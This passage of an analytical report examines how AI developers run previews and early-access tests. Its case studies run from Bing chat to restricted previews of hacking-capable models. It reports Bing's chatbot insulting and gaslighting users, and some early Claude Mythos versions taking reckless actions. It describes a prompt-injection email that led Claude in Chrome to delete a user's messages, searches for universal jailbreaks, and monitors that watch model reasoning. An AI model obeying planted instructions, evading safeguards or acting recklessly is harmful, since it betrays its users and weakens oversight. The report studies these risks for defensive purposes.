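Automatically collected data might not have helped either. Microsoft's *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience* (2019) says that the company relies heavily on diagnostic data to find problems before a general release. Such data works well for detecting crashes, but an update that deletes a folder, as it was coded to, may look like a success in the logs. OpenAI's A/B test similarly recorded flattery as user satisfaction.

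### Rules for triage

Triage is deciding which reports to deal with first and which should hold up the release. A developer could avoid much of the trouble described above by following four rules:

1. Write down the blocking conditions before the test starts. One might be that the model encourages a user to stop taking prescribed medicine, and another that expert testers object to its behaviour and nobody has yet investigated. Once good ratings have come in, people who want to launch will find it easy to argue that an awkward finding doesn't count.
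2. Name the person who can block the launch. It should be someone whose own targets do not depend on usage. If a more senior person can overrule them, that person should have to give the reasons in writing. After the GPT-4o update, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised it.
3. Rank reports by severity first, and use frequency only to order reports of similar severity. Three reports of deleted files should come before 3,000 votes for a new colour scheme. Reviewers should also read a sample of the most enthusiastic comments, since a user in trouble may be delighted with the model.
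4. Answer every severe report. An engineer should contact the tester, try to reproduce the fault, and treat it as new until the evidence links it to a known one. Microsoft's engineers could have separated the two Windows problems by asking testers which account they were signed in to.

The obvious objection is that testers often have vague misgivings, and a developer that stopped for all of them would never release anything. But a block can be temporary, lasting only long enough to investigate. Suppose that the misgivings are right with probability *p*, that a bad launch would cost *L* and that the delay costs *c*. If the investigation would reliably find a real fault, it is worth delaying when

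p × L > c

So even if the experts are right only one time in five, a delay is worthwhile whenever a bad launch would do more than five times as much harm as waiting. OpenAI might not have had to wait long in April 2025, because its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

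## What past previews caught and missed

Seven AI products that reached the public between 2023 and 2026 allow a comparison between what testing found and what users later encountered. The two oldest, Microsoft's Bing chat and Google's AI Overviews, ran on models far weaker than today's, and a current model would probably not make the same mistakes. But the reasons the tests fell short have less to do with the models, and they could recur.

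### Bing chat, 2022–2023

In early February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing & Edge*, from about a week later, describes the testers as "a select set of people" in more than 169 countries, without giving a total.

In its first results from the Bing preview, Microsoft reported that 71% of testers' ratings of the AI-written answers were a thumbs-up. Testers liked the citations but had trouble with fast-changing facts such as live sports scores. Microsoft also found that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit its "designed tone". Microsoft suspected that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft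 thought most testers would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

The phrase "designed tone" understated the problem. Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, published a disturbing conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it. After this and similar exchanges, Microsoft and OpenAI raced to reassure the public, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft soon limited testers to five turns per chat and 50 per day. In a second post under the same title, Microsoft said that the vast majority of testers found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

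If one chat in a hundred is that long, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, by the formula given earlier. Trouble could start after fifteen questions, which make only 30 messages with their replies, so chats long enough to cause it must have been at least as common. An employee could have held one in an afternoon, but Microsoft seems not to have expected that anybody would want to. It admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", and a few testers had chatted with it for two hours.

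Some earlier testers had already used Sydney. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using older models, though it did not disclose this at first. On 23 November 2022 a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that the bot had called her "irrelevant and doomed", as Matsakis (2023) recounts in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not understand and asked if the complaint was about Bing. When one user asked the bot how to give feedback, it answered that it was "perfect and superior", according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). Willison (2023) noted that the bot in the November thread argued and gaslit people as it did in February.

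Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases. But The Star reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix such aggressive replies, so some engineers may have known about the problem even if Parakhin did not. The complaint had been on a public forum for about eleven weeks when the preview opened.

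The February preview did better than the test in India. Microsoft learned of the fault and curbed it within weeks, while access was still restricted, by capping the length of chats. The cap was crude because it stopped long chats instead of making them safe. Microsoft then raised it to six turns, planned to raise it further, and let testers choose a precise, balanced or creative tone. By May 2023, it was calling the preview "critical to our success" (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft had good reason to describe an embarrassing month favorably, but the embarrassment would have been greater if everyone had been using the product.

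### AI Overviews, 2024

Google tested AI-written answers in its search engine for about a year before launching them to everyone in the US in May 2024 as AI Overviews. The testers had opted in through Search Labs, which Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls "our testbed for innovation". AI Overviews had barely left Search Labs, as Data Phoenix put it, when absurd answers began to spread on social media. One recommended eating rocks, and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

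Google published an explanation, *AI Overviews*, about two weeks after the launch. The company said it had hired or assigned people to attack the feature, checked its answers to samples of typical queries, and tried it on a share of real search traffic. The post does not mention the Search Labs volunteers, how many there were, or whether any had reported answers like these.

Google blamed most of the errors on its sources. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious web page discussed it. Google calls this a "data void". A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and AI Overviews found that page and repeated its advice. The advice about glue came from a joke on a discussion forum.

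The rarity of the questions explains the answer about eating rocks better than the one about putting glue on pizza. Few people wonder how many rocks to eat, but many must have had cheese slide off a pizza. And while each odd question may be rare, the underlying fault, treating jokes as advice, could affect answers to many questions, so a year of testing should have produced some examples.

One reason it apparently didn't is that Google drew its test questions from what people normally search for. A sample of typical queries includes common questions many times but omits questions nobody has asked. Live traffic has the same gap, so testing on a random sample of users would not have helped much here.

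People's motives also changed at launch. To a volunteer in Search Labs, a silly answer from an experiment was mildly funny. After the launch, the same answer was evidence that the world's main search engine was telling people to eat rocks, and others went looking for more. Google noticed "nonsensical new searches" that seemed designed to produce errors. It also said many screenshots were faked, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy that AI Overviews had never given.

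Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of query where they were not helping. It also reported content policy violations in fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. At that rate, a test would need about 21 million queries for a 95% chance of including a violation, and a billion different queries would produce up to about 140. But the figure covers harmful or obscene answers, and Google gave no rate for the merely ridiculous ones that people were sharing.

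### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic began a much smaller test in August 2025. Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that lets the Claude model click buttons, fill in forms and visit websites for its user. The pilot started with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's expensive Max plan, who joined through a waitlist. Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical.

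The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping the model will obey them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes an email with instructions to delete the user's messages for security reasons. Without the new defences, Claude deleted them and did not ask first.

Anthropic published attack success rates when it began the pilot of its browser extension. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that humans can't see, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Claude ran in a mode that doesn't ask permission for most steps in all these tests, so the rates are close to the worst case. Anthropic said it wanted the rate much closer to zero before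 releasing the extension more widely.

It opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November, relabelling it from research preview to beta, and to its other paid plans on 18 December. By then Anthropic had a harder test, with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and got 100 tries in each setting:

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from August | Safeguards from November |
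|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The August safeguards proved weak against this attacker. The November safeguards cut the rate for the older model by about four-fifths, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the newer model.

It is less clear how much Anthropic's 1,000 testers contributed to this. Anthropic had argued that internal tests could not reproduce how people really browse, and that the pilot would reveal new attacks. But in its November post, it credits training, better classifiers and expert attackers, and gives no example of an attack that a pilot user encountered. Anthropic had also advised testers to start with sites they trusted and to avoid financial, legal and medical ones. This was responsible, but it must have reduced their chances of meeting an attacker. Even if none of the 1,000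 had met a successful attack in three months, the rule of three would only have shown that fewer than about 0.3% of similar users would meet one in that time.

The small cohort was probably more useful for limiting harm while Anthropic worked on a fault it already knew about. Anthropic warned in November that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts on one person, each with a 1.4% chance of success, at least one succeeds about half the time. In 2026, Anthropic reported a rate below 0.08% in internal tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which would lower the chance over 50 attempts to about 4%.

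### The Gemini 2.5 Pro previews

Google revised Gemini 2.5 Pro while it was publicly available in the spring of 2025. Testers were self-selected, since anyone could use the model in the Gemini app and developers could access it through Google's API.

Testers may not have known which version they were using. Google updated the model in May, but the app did not signal the update. That same week, the app changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview", though Google said that only the name was different, according to Li in *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into ‘preview’*. A tester who compared notes from before and after the relabelling could easily have attributed any differences to the relabelling instead of the update.

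In early June, Google released an upgraded preview and said it would become the stable version in a couple of weeks. It had "addressed feedback" on the May version by improving the model's style and structure, so that answers were more creative and better formatted. This is the pattern that developers promise, with complaints arriving during the preview and a fix arriving before the finished product. (A different complaint about these previews, that they came without a safety report, is a matter for the section on voluntary promises.)

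Google did not say how many people had complained or exactly what they had complained about. Its evidence of improvement was a gain of 24 points on LMArena, where the new version scored 1470. On that site's scale, a 24-point lead means that voters prefer the new version only about 53% of the time. Votes on single answers are a suitable way to check a fix for formatting, which voters can see, but they would have been a poor check on a fix for a problem such as invented facts.

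### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, early testers were mostly delighted, but within a day many ordinary users were angry.

OpenAI chose GPT-5's early testers by invitation. Willison (2025) was one of five developers it asked to its headquarters to try the model for a couple of hours while a professional crew filmed them. They were paid for their time and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Willison then used GPT-5 for two weeks and called it "my new favorite model". An unknown number of other outsiders also had early access. One was the economist Tyler Cowen, who praised GPT-5 in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025) as a tool for learning about subjects such as Irish coinage disputes of 1724. The newsletter One Useful Thing praised the "extraordinary stuff" that GPT-5 did on its own initiative.

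The reviewers did find faults. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* reported that all of them were pleased, but that one, Dan Shipper, had caught the model confidently making things up when it answered without reasoning first. The most perceptive warning came in Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, where a developer judged GPT-5 exceptional at programming but worse at writing than GPT-4.5 and perhaps GPT-4o. The review predicted that most non-developers would not "get it" for a few months.

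The public complained mainly that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT without notice on the day it launched GPT-5. Some people lost a way of working they had built around a particular model, and others had grown attached to GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

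Sam Altman said on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it back. He called the sudden removal a mistake and said OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about what they liked in GPT-4o, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Later that month he admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch, according to Roytburg's (2025) *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

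Selection bias explains part of this. Developers and technology writers tested the model on code, research and, in Willison's case, drawings of pelicans riding bicycles. After the backlash began, Willison responded to a Reddit comment from someone who relied on GPT-4o for emotional nuance and roleplay. He wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025): "Emotional nuance is not a characteristic I would know how to test!"

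The cohort was also tiny. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). If 0.1% of users are strongly attached to a model, a random group of five has a 0.5% chance of including one of them, and a 95% chance requires a group of about 3,000. The share was probably higher in August 2025, before people had six months to move on.

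But even 3,000 well-chosen testers might have missed the problem, because OpenAI was testing the new model and the trouble came from removing the old one. Testers who still had GPT-4o couldn't report missing it. Willison had used GPT-5 for two weeks and was still surprised when the older models disappeared. OpenAI couldn't easily have seen users' attachment to GPT-4o in its usage figures either. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default, so people who loved it looked much the same in the logs as people who had never opened the model menu.

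OpenAI was arguably right to want people off GPT-4o. A few days before the launch, it had said that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the angriest users may have been the ones it was most worried about. That makes the lack of warning harder to defend, since people who rely on a chatbot during a bad period are poorly placed to cope with losing it overnight.

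OpenAI says the complaints directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and led it to offer settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It learned this from the full release, but might have learned it earlier from a preview.

### Home assistants in 2026

Two companies have recently run long early-access programmes for voice assistants, and their records differ.

Google began offering Gemini for Home, the replacement for Google Assistant on its smart speakers, to US users in late October 2025, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Early Access To Gemini For Home Voice Assistant* (2025) reported. Google expanded access country by country, often by sending invitations through its app. From 27 May 2026, nearly all existing users in 19 countries could opt in, but Google has not said how many did. Google's *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (2026) told Australian testers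 that they were "a crucial part of building it" and could complain by saying "Hey Google, send feedback" to the speaker.

During early access to Gemini for Home, saying "turn off the kitchen" could turn off every smart device in the house. Google fixed this in an update that its product chief for Gemini for Home attributed to early-access feedback, according to Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*. Google's release notes (2026) list many more fixes. In May the company fixed a fault that mixed up AM and PM when people set alarms, and reduced how often Gemini wrongly said it couldn't do something, such as play music. Google doesn't say which of these problems testers reported and which its own engineers found. It also says that Gemini helped write the release notes and that they may need corrections.

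This is a success for early access, though an untidy one. Volunteers are well suited to finding faults like these because they give a speaker the same few commands every day, notice at once when the wrong light goes out, and can report it easily. The programme has also lasted long enough for Google to fix faults and hear whether the fixes worked. T3's *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* found that some users were still unhappy after a later round of requested changes. But most of those features were still in early access, so Google had not yet presented the product as finished.

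Amazon began early access to Alexa+ in March 2025 for people who joined a waitlist or bought a newer Echo speaker, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). About nine months later, it had "tens of millions of customers" using the assistant. On 4 February 2026, Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the US at $19.99 a month or, according to Amazon (2026), at no extra cost for Prime members.

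TechRadar's *Alexa+ is now available for free to everyone in the US* reported that early adopters were still finding lots of problems, and advised readers to be cautious. The preview had at least ten million customers, so even a fault affecting one in a million would reach at least ten people, and Amazon almost certainly received reports. It may have judged the remaining faults tolerable. That could be a reasonable decision, because a product with tens of millions of users will always have some unhappy ones. Amazon's account of the programme emphasised use, citing twice as many conversations as before, three times the purchases and five times the recipe requests. People were talking to Alexa+ more, but some of the extra conversation could have been people repeating themselves.

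### Comparing the cases

| Outcome | Test phase | Testers | Fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught and fixed | Bing chat preview, February 2023 | Selected users in over 169 countries | Hostile replies in long chats | Microsoft capped the length of chats |
| Caught and fixed | Claude in Chrome, August–November 2025 | 1,000 subscribers from a waitlist | Hidden instructions that hijack the model | Anthropic already knew of the fault, and greatly reduced it before widening access |
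| Caught and fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro previews, spring 2025 | Anyone | Style and structure of answers | Google revised the model before the stable version |
| Caught and fixed | Gemini for Home, from October 2025 | Invited users, later nearly anyone in 19 countries | Wrong lights, wrong alarm times | Google made repairs while early access continued |
| Caught but released anyway | Bing chat test in India, 2022 | Undisclosed | Insulting replies | The same behaviour appeared in the 2023 preview |
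| Caught but released anyway | Alexa+, March 2025–February 2026 | Tens of millions, by waitlist or purchase | Various complaints | Amazon opened it to all US customers |
| Not caught | AI Overviews in Search Labs, 2023–2024 | Volunteers, number undisclosed | Jokes repeated as advice | Google restricted the feature after launch |
| Not caught | GPT-5 early access, summer 2025 | Five developers and some other reviewers | Distress at losing GPT-4o | OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days |

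The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the Windows 10 update that deleted files were also caught but released anyway.

The cases in the table are biased towards failure, so counting them would not give a success rate for previews. When a tester reports a fault and an engineer fixes it, usually nobody outside the company hears of it, whereas journalists can write about a failed preview for weeks. The successes in the table also rest largely on the developers' own accounts, which may be biased towards success.

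Two misses are not many to generalise from, but both faults depended on conditions that began only at launch. People started competing to get embarrassing answers from AI Overviews once it was on everyone's search page, and users did not lose GPT-4o until OpenAI removed it. More testers of the same kind, using the products in the same way, would probably have missed both faults.

Before release, a developer can sometimes create a condition that the preview lacks. Google could have offered Search Labs volunteers a prize for the most ridiculous answer they could get, much as OpenAI offered credits for the best feedback on ChatGPT. OpenAI could have hidden GPT-4o from a small random group of users for two weeks, given them a button to bring it back, and counted how many pressed it.

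## Limited previews of models with dangerous capabilities

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each limited access to a model because it was very good at finding security flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Most of the previews described so far were small because the product might not work properly. Software maintainers can use this ability to repair flaws, but criminals can also use it to break in. All three developers therefore gave access to selected organisations first, so that defenders could use the model before attackers could.

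Limiting access to a preview conflicts with its usual purpose, which is to gather feedback from many varied testers. When a developer wants to keep a capability away from attackers, each additional tester is another person who might misuse the model or give someone else access.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was the main reason the company did not make the model generally available. In April it instead offered access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. Fixing one flaw in an operating system protects everyone who runs it, so even a few partners can help many people. Anthropic's terms allowed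 the partners to use the model only for defensive cybersecurity.

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends, before allowing wide internal use. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its own computer systems. The review went well, and employees got an early version on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published the system card.

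Use inside the company normally counts as the safe first step of a release. That makes less sense for a model that can act on the company's code and servers, because employees then give it access to systems it could damage. The review therefore addressed a real risk, but it lasted only a day. If the reviewers had run 10,000 tasks and seen nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, serious misbehaviour could still occur in up to 3 of every 10,000 tasks, and a company full of programmers would run that many quickly. Early internal versions did take some reckless actions, though rarely. Anthropic also said that it found problems in its own safety processes only after employees had started using the model.

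Before outside partners got access, Anthropic tested the model's hacking skills, including on a recent version of the Firefox browser, and ran trials to measure how much it would help people with dangerous biology. It also looked for signs that the model could evade safeguards or deliberately underperform on tests. Outside groups, some of them government bodies, tested it for risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Overall, Anthropic found that the model was its best-aligned so far, but that its rare bad actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

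Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it assesses the risks of more capable models. According to a footnote in the system card, the policy did not require Anthropic to restrict access to this model. Anthropic had judged catastrophic risks under the policy to be low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model, though it was very unsure about this. The decision to restrict access therefore rested on Anthropic's judgement about hacking, and was more cautious than the policy required. Anthropic could presumably have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy.

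Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the stages in which access widened. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, then gave a successor model, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to take two of its top models offline. It later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. With later versions, Anthropic moved from choosing partners to taking applications, and security teams and life scientists can now apply through separate verification programmes. Anthropic keeps the users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

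Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. It instead built a parallel series, Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos Preview therefore gave an idea of what a future public model could do, apart from whatever Anthropic decided to block, but was not itself an early version of a product that everyone would later get.

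### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's announcement, President Trump signed an executive order concerning who gets such models first. He had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it would make American companies less competitive. The order required federal agencies to produce two things by 1 August, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

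The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified set of tests for hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies could share their assessments with developers and researchers where they thought it appropriate.

The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joins may do any of the following:

- ask the government whether a model in development is likely to count as covered;
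- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The word "other" means that the government is the first trusted tester and that the 30 days come before a limited preview. News reports tended to describe them as 30 days before the wider release. If a developer used the full period and then held a preview as long as OpenAI's thirteen-day preview of GPT-5.6, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did.

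The order states that nothing in the framework authorises compulsory licensing or clearance. Morrison Foerster suggests that developers might volunteer anyway for reasons such as building credibility with national security agencies and having a say in who the trusted partners are. The export controls on Anthropic's models in the same month may have added another reason, because a company that has just seen the government force a competitor's product offline may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary request.

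### GPT-5.6

OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 preview 24 days after the order was issued, before the framework existed, so the company and the government had to improvise. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and the government gave feedback. The list was due to grow a week later.

Accounts differ on how much power the government had over the choice of partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it kept officials informed. Constantin reported that the government had approved each name individually, and Roytburg and Nolan also understood from the company that customers needed clearance. The government's approval probably was required, since there would be little point in asking for feedback on a list and then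 ignoring it.

Before the preview, OpenAI spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards. It used its models to search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards on many different requests. The search took more than 700,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to about 80 high-end AI chips running for a year. Outside experts attacked the safeguards by hand and continued during the preview. OpenAI also had a process for reproducing newly discovered jailbreaks and adding them to its tests.

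OpenAI also measured what the model could do without much help. In trials on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete, working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. It still preferred a phased release, partly because no benchmark could cover every way people might combine the model with other tools.

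So OpenAI, like Anthropic, restricted access to a model that had not crossed the relevant threshold in its own published rules. Both companies gave sensible reasons, but an outsider could not have predicted either preview from the rules and would struggle to predict the next one.

The first GPT-5.6 partners reached the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Unlike Anthropic's terms, OpenAI's announcement did not limit partners to security work. OpenAI wanted to know whether legitimate users could still complete their normal work "reliably and efficiently" with the safeguards on. Delays from the safeguards' checks mattered as well as refusals, because a slow answer could be nearly as useless as no answer to a security team responding to a break-in. A slower check reviewed all of a flagged account's relevant conversations. This can help distinguish a user who repairs their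 own company's servers from one who probes other people's, even when their individual questions look alike.

OpenAI argued that such restrictions should not become the default because they keep the best tools from ordinary users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It had accepted the restriction as the quickest route to a wide release, which came on 9 July. OpenAI makes money by selling access, so its objection is to be expected. Its point about defenders is still good, because far more than 20 organisations have networks to protect.

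### Gemini 4 Argon and the Fairwind Program

Google built its list of partners before it had the model. On 2 September it launched the Fairwind Program with more than 650 participating organisations (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). They started with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and CodeMender, a tool that uses it to find flaws and write fixes. Google gave priority to governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals and power networks, and companies whose software many others build on.

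The conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* are stricter in almost every respect than the preview terms described earlier. Google runs background checks on applicants' security history and ethical conduct. An approved organisation can give access only to its own teams for security, incident response and penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission). It must track what those employees do with the model, and it can't share or resell access. It may take apart malicious software or simulate an attack, but only for defence or academic research.

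On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced Google's new flagship as "rolling out soon". Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding the model, its most powerful, from the public for now. A set of Fairwind partners and Google's own teams got first access, to a version without the guardrails that normally limit help with hacking.

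Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that, according to Google, internal and external red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had already tested Argon's safeguards. The safeguards covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Monitors also watched the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it mid-task. Google was still adjusting the guardrails using early testers' feedback and was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation.

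The restriction lasted thirteen days, the same as for GPT-5.6. On 13 October, Google listed Argon as generally available on its API. That day, subscribers to two of Google's paid plans could use it in the Gemini app and in search, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), and Google was adding hundreds more partners to Fairwind.

The version with fewer guardrails stayed restricted, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* also describe it as generally available, "behind the Fairwind Program allowlist". This just about fits the usual meaning of the term if only approved defenders count as eligible customers. Google and Anthropic now have much the same arrangement, with a guarded model for the public and a less restricted version for people they have checked. For the less restricted version, the end of the preview changes the label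 and the level of support but hardly changes who can use it.

### What vetted security teams can find out

Partners like these can answer some questions better than any open preview could. When a model reports a flaw in a program, the people who maintain the program are best placed to judge whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, used Argon in a scheme that scans public infrastructure for free. Google said that the model found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, that the flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and that earlier leading models had missed it.

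Vetted partners are also well suited to finding harmless requests that the safeguards wrongly block, because so few of their requests are malicious. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard blocks 90% of malicious security requests and 1% of legitimate ones. If 1 in 10,000 requests from vetted partners is malicious, about 99% of the partner requests it blocks are legitimate. If 1 in 20 requests from the public is malicious, only about 17% of the public requests it blocks are legitimate.

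| Out of 10,000 security requests | Vetted partners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 1 | 500 |
| Malicious requests blocked | About 1 | 450 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 100 | 95 |
| Share of blocks that are mistakes | 99% | 17% |

The developer can treat nearly every blocked request from a vetted partner as a mistake, without having to determine the user's intent. If the requests came from the public, most blocks would be correct, and someone would have to review them one by one to find the mistakes.

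Finding a mistake doesn't take many requests, either. If the safeguard wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, 300 of them give a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrongful block. Measuring the rate takes more, because requests from the same organisation resemble each other. On the assumptions used earlier, 20 organisations could never supply more than about 2,000 effectively independent requests. With that many, the margin of error would be roughly 0.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%.

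Two problems could make testers' feedback less useful for adjusting guardrails. First, professionals may phrase their requests differently from other legitimate users. A bank's security team knows how to explain that it has permission to attack a server, but a student practising on an old laptop may not think to mention permission and so may be blocked more often. The second problem is specific to Argon. The Fairwind partners who used it without its cyber guardrails couldn't report wrongly blocked answers, so they could say little about how well those guardrails worked. But Google was adjusting the guardrails based on testers' feedback, so some testers presumably tried the guarded version as well.

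A developer that has both versions can compare them directly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. It attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards intervening. If so, the safeguards reduce performance on that kind of work by less than one percentage point. Anthropic did not publish the same comparison for its hacking tests, where the reduction is probably much larger.

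Developers learn much less about misuse from partners, because they choose partners who are unlikely to attempt it. If 20 approved companies use a model for two weeks and nobody builds a cyberweapon, that doesn't show whether the safeguards work, because the same result would be expected even if they didn't. Evidence that the safeguards can stop an attacker has to come from the red teams, who are paid to act as attackers.

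Developers also learn almost nothing about ordinary conversation from these cohorts. If each of Fairwind's 650 original partners had given ten employees access, there would have been 6,500 users. By OpenAI's estimate, four or five of 6,500 randomly chosen ChatGPT users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But the Fairwind employees are at work, using a tool for examining code through an account their employer has to monitor, and hardly anyone in that position would tell it about hearing voices.

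Anthropic moved its tests of how Mythos Preview handles ordinary conversation, including those on suicide, eating disorders, child safety and political bias, to an appendix because it considered them less relevant when so few people would have the model. That was reasonable for a model that only security teams would use. GPT-5.6 and Argon were different because each went from a short list of organisations to a mass audience in under two weeks. The GPT-5.6 preview did not even include ChatGPT. Nearly everything OpenAI and Google knew about how these models would treat a lonely or confused user must have come from their own tests and from earlier models, including OpenAI's replays of old conversations.

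### How long the head start lasts

The main argument for these previews is that they give trusted organisations time to strengthen their systems before attackers get the same capability. Flynn, who leads security and privacy at Google, calls this period a "vital adaptation window".

How much a limited preview helps depends on how quickly defenders can find a flaw, write a repair, test it and get everyone to install it. According to Flynn, writing a repair by hand can take weeks, while CodeMender produces one in minutes. If a partner still works by hand, thirteen days may not be enough to fix even one difficult flaw. If the automatic repairs are as good as Google claims, thirteen days could be enough to fix many, but hospitals and power companies would still need time to install the repairs because they can't casually restart their machines.

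A head start can also end sooner than the developer wants if another company releases a similar model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while writing about a third as much. The public could use Sol from 9 July, 93 days after the date of Anthropic's system card. By that measure, the Glasswing partners had a lead of about three months. The real lead was probably longer, because ExploitBench is only one test and Sol's safeguards would have stopped many attackers from using its full ability.

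Those safeguards now matter more than the length of the preview. Once anyone can buy a version with safeguards, defenders keep an advantage only if the safeguards hold. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak for the public version of Argon would get much of what Fairwind's partners have, without a background check.

### Who is left out

An organisation that isn't on the list has to defend itself without the model, possibly against attackers who have something nearly as good. The June order partly addresses this by directing the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models. These organisations are the least likely to have a security team that could pass Google's checks, or the staff to act on a hundred newly discovered flaws. Google also tells applicants to go through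 their Google Cloud account team, which is less convenient for a hospital that uses a competitor's cloud. A small hospital may still benefit without using the model itself if its software supplier is a partner.

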